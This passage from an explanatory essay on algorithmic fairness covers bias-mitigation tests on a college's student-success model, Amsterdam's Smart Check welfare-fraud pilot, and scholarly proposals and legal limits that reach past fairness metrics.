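Reject Option relabels students whose scores are close to the cut-off. Bias Mitigation uses a second model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students.

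This was a fault of implementation. McConvey and colleagues tested it by rerunning both methods with the disadvantaged group defined as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success. Reject Option then narrowed the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but it missed 50 percent of the domestic students who struggled, up from 44 percent. Bias Mitigation changed no predictions, because the adapted method could only correct a minority.

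The new definition doesn't fix a more basic problem, which is that the software treats predicted success as the favourable result, even though students at this college who are predicted to succeed don't get a call. An adjustment that "favours" a group spares some of its members an unnecessary and perhaps stigmatising call, but removes others from the list of people who get help. A college cannot learn from group size or the rate of predicted success which of these effects matters more to its students.

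Another method, which flips selected predictions, succeeded on its own terms and still made the system worse at its job:

| | Women before | Men before | Women after | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful students correctly predicted | 96.6% | 93.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Struggling students missed | 56.1% | 40.6% | 83.7% | 73.4% |

The gap in the first row, which equal opportunity measures, almost disappeared. The gap in the second row shrank too, from 15.5 to 10.3 points, so the model also moved closer to equalised odds. Yet it now missed most struggling students of both sexes. This is a fault of the metrics, which measure the gap between groups but not how well the model works for either. McConvey and colleagues call results like this "fairness theatre", where dashboard numbers improve while students' burdens stay the same or grow.

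A fourth method came closest to demographic parity by predicting success for about half of every group. McConvey and colleagues judge it useless because each of the college's 15 advisers would have to contact about 100 of the 3,000 new students in the first weeks of term. That objection is fair for this college, but the method found far more of the students who needed help. The share of struggling international students it missed fell from 56 to 9 percent, though it also flagged half of the international students who were going to succeed. A college with many more advisers might still find the method useful.

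The other two methods changed little. One of them altered 23 predictions when applied to age and none when applied to gender or residency.

None of the six methods reliably helped the smallest group, students whose gender the college recorded as unknown. The test data contained 42 of them, of whom 18 succeeded. Three methods raised the share of those successes they predicted correctly from 67 to 72 percent, but this is a difference of one student, and any metric is of limited use for a group this small.

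The study has other limits. It covers one college, and nobody could check the replica against the vendor's model. "Struggling" also includes students who left because they ran out of money or transferred elsewhere. Most importantly, the researchers counted errors in past data, so they could not observe whether a call from an adviser would have helped anyone graduate.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

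Amsterdam tested its system on people whose benefits were at stake. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of these investigations had found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and avoid bias. It shared its code and test results with journalists, who describe the technical work in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the politics in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

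The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants.

These are the original model's results. "Wrongly flagged" means that the application did not deserve investigation:

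| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure. The city chose the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

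This is a reasonable aim, but the measure does little to protect an honest applicant. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate, in the third row, multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate. That share was 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for the others. If the city had wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group, Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have had a 28 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. The 53 and 40 percent figures also depend on officials' judgements of what deserved investigation, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

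People with a non-Western nationality were also almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged by the model. To correct this, the city changed the weight of the training examples. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and errors in the training data.

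On the test applications, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became nearly equal. But the gap between these two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew.

The city also measured its own caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before automating a task. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the original model had been biased against men and foreigners. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, states that the new model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost every sensitive characteristic.

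In March 2022, the Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, called on the city to stop the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups exposed, such as women with a migration background.

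The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

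Part of this was due to faulty implementation. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low for real applicants, a problem the city could have fixed by raising it.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may be part of it because the pilot was small. Suppose it had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. The difference would be 18 people, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Whatever the cause, equal results on the 2021 and 2022 applications did not guarantee equal results in 2023.

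In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said of a biased algorithm, "I would have found it very difficult to justify". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. According to the Pulitzer Center, the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

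The city went back to screening by caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this decision also had consequences for fairness. Nobody knows whether applicants are better off without the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, it had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the biases of the two over the same period.

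### Where measurement or enforcement helped

Measurement helped Amsterdam in one respect by giving the city a reason to stop after 1,600 applications. Other welfare agencies ran their systems for longer without checking. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. After journalists found that it did, the city suspended the model. According to the Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam gave up on an improved version because the city could not rule out that features such as language skills were related to nationality or origin.

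Sweden's social insurance agency also withdrew a model for detecting benefit fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. Journalists had reported in November 2024 that the model flagged some groups disproportionately, and the data protection authority took up the case in June 2025. In all three places, comparing groups helped end the use of a suspect system. Withdrawing a system spares people from being wrongly flagged by it, but doesn't make the remaining procedures fair.

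Measurement can also lead to a better model, as it did with the health-cost tool. The researchers tested the new label only on past records, so they showed that it improved the selection of patients but not that it improved their health.

The best field evidence that enforcing a numerical rule can help comes from outside computing. In the French chess study, women's play improved after teams had to include some women. That rule is looser than demographic parity. It also differed from the adjustments in Ontario and Amsterdam because a club could not comply by relabelling anyone and had to find women who could play.

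## Proposals that look beyond the metrics

No fairness metric's formula includes the number of advisers a college has or where a city sets its cut-off, though either can matter more to people than a gap between groups. Many critics therefore want to evaluate more than the algorithm. They disagree about what to include and who should judge it, and few of them specify what would count as failure.

### The people around the tool

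Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, blame a standard method of computer science called abstraction, in which engineers treat each part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. This works well for software. But whether a court treats people fairly depends on its judges, lawyers and police as well as its risk score, so an engineer who models only the score leaves out most of what needs to be fair. They describe five traps:

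- *Framing:* modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair.
- *Portability:* moving a tool to a setting it was not designed for.
- *Formalism:* expecting a formula to capture everything people mean by fairness.
- *Ripple effect:* overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- *Solutionism:* overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no technology.

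*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives an example from Kentucky, where judges began using risk scores to set bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the scores were no more racially biased than the judges had been. Judges in rural, mostly white counties eased bail more in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

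For example, suppose 70 percent of white defendants and 20 percent of Black defendants are in rural counties, and the release rate rises by 15 percentage points there and 5 points in cities. The release rate then rises by 12 points for white defendants and 7 for Black defendants. An auditor who examined only the scores would find no reason for the difference.

Selbst and colleagues ask designers to draw the boundaries of their models widely enough to include people such as these judges. This is good advice, but it is part of a list of five mistakes to avoid, and a court could avoid them all and still not know whether its use of the score was fair.

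Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that algorithmic fairness, as the field now defines it, is too narrow to accommodate structural injustice in Young's sense, which arises from ordinary social processes and may have no single culprit. She proposes a broader "responsible algorithmic fairness" to correct this. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, use Young's account of responsibility to argue that many people besides software engineers have a duty to pursue fairness. For a pretrial score, these might include legislators, court officials and voters. But when so many people share a duty, it is hard to say which of them has failed to meet it.

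### Starting from a complaint

Political philosophers who do ideal theory describe a just world and compare ours with it, while those who do non-ideal theory start from an actual injustice and look for its causes. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) argues that using fairness metrics is a small-scale form of ideal theory. A researcher imagines a fair world in which some rate is equal for every group, measures how far the real rates are from equal, and changes the algorithm to reduce the difference.

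This approach can miss an injustice that doesn't depend on how people are treated relative to one another. A judge who denies everyone parole treats all groups alike, as does Fleisher's college that rejects everybody, but the judge also violates everyone's right to due process.

It can also lead to a bad remedy. Lipton and other colleagues had earlier studied graduate admissions in computer science, using a model required to select men and women at equal rates without considering gender directly. The model equalised admission rates by favouring applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalising applicants in those with more men, such as machine learning. It therefore penalised women applying in the most male-dominated subfields along with the men.

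Fazelpour and Lipton would instead ask what caused the disparity, how a proposed change would affect the wider system over time, and who is responsible for acting. They treat an ideal such as equal admission rates as a hypothesis about what would solve the problem. People can test it by checking whether the original complaint persists, and should revise it if so. The weakness of this approach is that it requires a great deal of causal knowledge. If sex affects education and education affects hiring, someone still has to work out how much of the hiring gap the employer should repair.

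These proposals also suggest a useful way to interpret the conflict between metrics. A decision-maker controls only their own decisions, while the base rates come from the whole of society. On this reading, the theorems show that one organisation can't end every disparity by itself, which is a much weaker claim than that fairness is impossible.

### Green's three steps for a pretrial score

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, turns similar ideas into a procedure. He calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness, because it looks at one decision in isolation, and proposes a substantive alternative with three steps:

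1. Ask whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, the ordinary metrics are appropriate.
2. Otherwise, look for reforms. A relational reform reduces the disparity before the decision, and a structural reform reduces the harm the decision does to people it goes against.
3. Ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms. Sometimes none can.

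For a pretrial risk score, Green answers yes to both questions in the first step. He attributes Black defendants' higher risk of reoffending to past and present discrimination, and points out that detention makes people more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work later. Relational reforms would include better access to housing and education, which reduces crime. Structural reforms would include detaining fewer people and supporting those at high risk. Algorithms could help clear old criminal records or decide who most needs support.

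Suppose a county has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants. If released, 300 of the Black defendants and 200 of the white defendants would be rearrested, and the risk score correctly identifies all of them. At first, the court detains everyone rated high-risk. It then adopts a structural reform and detains only the tenth of high-risk defendants in each group who are charged with violent felonies.

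| | Black defendants detained | White defendants detained | Share of high-risk defendants detained, in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 300 | 200 | 100% |
| After the reform | 30 | 20 | 10% |

The reform keeps 450 people out of jail and cuts the difference between the groups from 100 people to 10. But the score is equally well calibrated before and after, and equalised odds holds both times, so an auditor using either metric would find no change. The reform does show up in demographic parity, because the gap in detention rates falls from 10 percentage points to 1, although Black defendants are still one and a half times as likely to be detained.

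The reform also has a possible drawback, since by assumption all 450 people released would be rearrested unless something else changed. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without seeing more reoffending. He also cites evidence that detention prevents crime in the short term but increases it later, with no net effect. A county could check whether the same was true there. If crime rose, much of the harm might fall on the communities the reform was meant to help, a risk Corbett-Davies and Goel also saw in unequal cut-offs.

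Green describes his approach as an escape from the conflict between metrics, which is literally true only of relational reforms that make the base rates equal. Structural reforms leave the mathematical conflict in place but make it matter less.

Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in answering the questions and the public to decide whether to use an algorithm at all. He accepts that his method provides no precise roadmap and considers this a strength, because what reformers can achieve varies so much from place to place. This flexibility is reasonable as political advice, but it makes the method as a whole hard to test, even though a county can test each reform.

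### Counting days in jail

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, would judge an algorithmic score by its effect on people's lives. They object that most fairness metrics are based on the decision-maker's own goal. If a firm could predict productivity perfectly and hired only to maximise profit, its hiring would satisfy predictive parity by definition.

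One of their examples shows how such a metric can improve while inequality grows. Two groups are the same size, and half of each is productive. Each person in the richer group starts with one unit of income, each person in the poorer group starts with none, and a job adds one unit. Under affirmative action, a firm hires everyone in the poorer group and the productive half of the richer one, so everyone has at least one unit. If the firm drops the policy and hires only productive people, it achieves predictive parity, but a quarter of the combined population has no income.

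In a later review, *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) proves more generally that as decisions approach the best possible ones for the decision-maker, predictive parity and equalised odds both come close to holding, however unequal the groups are. Demographic parity may not come close to holding under the same conditions.

Kasy and Abebe tried their approach on the COMPAS data, counting scores above 4 as high, as ProPublica did. They estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under three sets of scores: the actual scores, scores lowered by one point for Black defendants and raised by one point for white defendants, and scores based on perfect prediction, with 10 for everyone who reoffended and 1 for everyone else.

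| | Reoffended, among those above 4 (Black, white) | Average days in jail, Black | Average days in jail, white | Gap in days | Spread of jail time (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 days |
| Actual scores | 64%, 60% | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 65.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 days |

Predictive parity, in the first column of figures, improves with each row. The racial gap in jail time is nearly twice as large with the actual scores as with the adjusted ones, and perfect prediction hardly changes it. But perfect prediction makes jail time much more unequal among defendants in general and adds 13 days to the average.

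However, about two-thirds of the reduction in the racial gap from adjusting the scores comes from keeping white defendants in jail a week longer. Black defendants spend only four days less there. This is progress if the goal is to reduce inequality between groups, but not if every day in jail counts as a harm, because the average time in jail rises slightly.

The estimates also assume that, among defendants with the same recorded features, such as age and previous offences, the score is unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. Kasy and Abebe call this assumption strong. If an unrecorded fact raises both a defendant's score and their time in jail, the method will overestimate the score's effect.

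They set out a general method for such audits. The auditor first chooses an outcome, a measure of inequality or welfare, and a population. The effect of replacing one algorithm with another is then approximately

change in the measure = α × average of [Δw(x) × n(x)]

Here Δw(x) is the change in the chance of the decision for people with features x, n(x) is the effect of that decision on the measure for those people, and α is the share of the population that the algorithm makes decisions about. If a new score raises the chance of detention by 10 percentage points for half of all defendants, and detention adds 40 days in jail, average jail time among defendants rises by two days (0.5 × 0.1 × 40). The method requires records of similar people who got each decision, and a court that detains everyone with a score of 10 has no records of people with that score who were released.

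This is the easiest of the broader proposals to test, because it produces a number that can rise or fall. But someone has to choose the measure, so Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to set an algorithm's goal. They suggest using actual decisions to infer how much weight each person's welfare receives. Suppose a training place costs $1,000 and would raise Ann's income by $2,000 or Bob's by $500. An agency that trains Bob but not Ann is acting as if a dollar for Bob were worth more than $2 and a dollar for Ann less than 50 cents. Kasy and Abebe treat such weights as one measure of social power, although the agency may have misjudged who would benefit.

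### Designing the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is effectively a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole organisation that makes decisions, and a statistical property of a score has little to do with how people fare. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed, which many legal scholars oppose for reasons unrelated to race.

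He proposes instead to study how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", from the goals that officials set to the handling of individual cases. Setting those goals is hard. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials usually discover what they value by choosing between actual policies. But a learning algorithm needs its goal in advance, and if officials can't supply one, engineers may choose whichever goal is convenient.

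The cut-off for detention depends on how bad people consider jail compared with crime. In the earlier bail example, it rises from 25 to 50 percent if people consider detention half as bad as the crime instead of a quarter as bad. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even short detention does such grave harm that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Other researchers could dispute their survey, but it measures how people weigh detention against crime, which no comparison of error rates can do.

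How an agency spends its budget is also part of the design. Juan Carlos Perdomo shows that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending its budget on helping more people than on predicting more accurately who needs help. The Ontario college might similarly have done better to hire another adviser.

Narayanan emphasises explanations and appeals for individual cases. Dutch authorities used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan considers the lack of a way to appeal a common fault of such systems. Organisations resist adding appeals because appeals require staff, and they often automated to save on staff.

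Narayanan wants democratic politics to decide questions of value. In 2016, Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it had chosen for cost and efficiency, and white residents in those cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in those neighbourhoods. Scholars can write a fairness definition to support almost any view of how much Amazon should do about this, but Narayanan doubts that any such definition will last without public support. Green would give disadvantaged communities a larger say. The difference matters because redistribution is unpopular in the United States, as Narayanan acknowledges, and a majority could decide to leave the gap as it is.

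### Algorithmic reparation

In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) reject fairness as a goal. They argue that the usual metrics rest on the assumption that society mostly gives people what they deserve, and they want algorithms to direct resources to people society has deprived of them.

Davis and colleagues discuss a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. It ignored gender, but it learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and marked down applicants from women's colleges. Amazon tried to correct it and eventually gave up. Davis and colleagues would have the tool take gender into account and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, with further adjustments for race, age and disability. For COMPAS, they suggest a higher risk threshold for Black defendants and corrections for heavy policing in poor communities. They would rather not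 use a tool at all if it can't serve such ends.

Davis and colleagues want affected communities to help design the systems, and archivists to help choose the data. Their proposal confronts past discrimination more directly than the other proposals do, but someone would still have to decide how large each adjustment should be and when it should end. They expect public resistance, and they acknowledge that the law often prevents organisations from using or even collecting the necessary data.

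### What the law allows

American law is a serious obstacle to any remedy that treats people differently by race. The 1991 amendment that added business necessity to employment law also forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. The changes that Davis and colleagues suggest for Amazon would probably break that rule. The Constitution requires a court or other public body that classifies people by race to have a compelling reason and a narrowly designed rule. The Supreme Court doesn't accept discrimination by society at large as such a reason, and in 2023 it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A separate risk threshold for Black defendants would therefore be very unlikely to survive a legal challenge.

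Green's structural reforms are much safer, because a court can stop detaining people for misdemeanours without knowing anyone's race. The same is true of replacing a biased outcome label or dropping an unnecessary requirement.

Disparate-impact law is the main American rule about unequal results, and the federal government has largely turned against it. An executive order of 23 April 2025 made its enforcement a low priority for agencies. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding, which include many police forces and courts. In a June 2026 opinion, it also attacked the employment guidelines. Workers can still sue under the employment statute, but a 2001 Supreme Court ruling prevents private individuals from suing to enforce the disparate-impact rules for federally funded bodies. A defendant who objects to the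 unequal effects of a pretrial score therefore has little prospect of a federal disparate-impact claim.

Britain has kept a comparable rule. Kasy notes that the British and European concept of indirect discrimination imperfectly resembles disparate impact. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Public bodies must also consider equality before they act. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never checking whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex, though the court did not find that it was.

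British law limits group-conscious remedies too. An employer may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified rival, but generally can't hold that group to a lower standard.

### The case for keeping the metrics

A table of error rates by race and sex would have done much to meet the duty that South Wales Police breached. Metrics are easy to compute, often even for outsiders, and disputes about them can be settled faster than disputes about whether a score reinforces a social hierarchy. ProPublica needed only public records and some arithmetic to challenge COMPAS, Northpointe could answer with its own figures, and Chouldechova could check both.

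Metrics can also expose gaps between groups, and Narayanan accepts that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised, automated system than in thousands of scattered human decisions. He credits public scrutiny with several improvements, including changes to how Facebook delivers advertisements and to a British police tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods, though he considers such successes rare. Davis and colleagues praise audits by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, that led companies to make facial recognition more accurate for dark-skinned women. Those audits compared error rates between groups, much as fairness metrics do.

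The broader standards are harder to audit. Their authors mostly don't specify what would count as failure, so the last column of this table gives the most natural test:

| Proposal | What it evaluates | Who decides | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selbst and colleagues | The tool and the people around it | Designers | People respond to the tool in ways nobody considered |
| Kasirzadeh | The social processes behind the data | Many people share responsibility, according to Lin and Chen | Hard to specify |
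| Fazelpour and Lipton | Causes of an injustice and effects of a remedy | Whoever is responsible for acting | The complaint persists |
| Green | Disparities before a decision and harm after it | The public, with a strong voice for disadvantaged groups | Neither the disparity nor the harm shrinks |
| Kasy and Abebe | Effects on welfare, and control over goals | Whoever chooses the measure | Estimated inequality grows or welfare falls |
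| Narayanan | The whole organisation | Democratic politics | People can't understand or correct decisions about them |
| Davis and colleagues | Whether resources reach people who were denied them | Affected communities, with specialists | The inequality remains |

An organisation could also exploit the vaguer standards. Green concedes that supporters of the formal approach tend to answer no to both of his opening questions, even about pretrial detention. A company that gave the same answers could carry on as before.

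But organisations also exploit metrics. Fazelpour and Lipton cite Pymetrics, a hiring company that called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity. A tool that scored people at random would satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds, apart from chance variation. Narayanan knows of no vendor of hiring tools that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video, one video-interview tool gave the candidate a much higher score.

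The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Fazelpour and Lipton call many of the metrics useful diagnostics, and Narayanan would use them as warnings but never as constraints. Some researchers who have defended accurate prediction also oppose enforcing the metrics. One is Goel, who defends the single cut-off. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots, Goel and colleagues argue that popular fairness constraints often make things worse for marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

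Using a metric as a warning also lets people apply it to something other than the algorithm. In Kentucky, comparing release rates rather than scores by race would have shown that white defendants were benefiting more. Repeating the comparison within each county would then have pointed to the judges as a cause.
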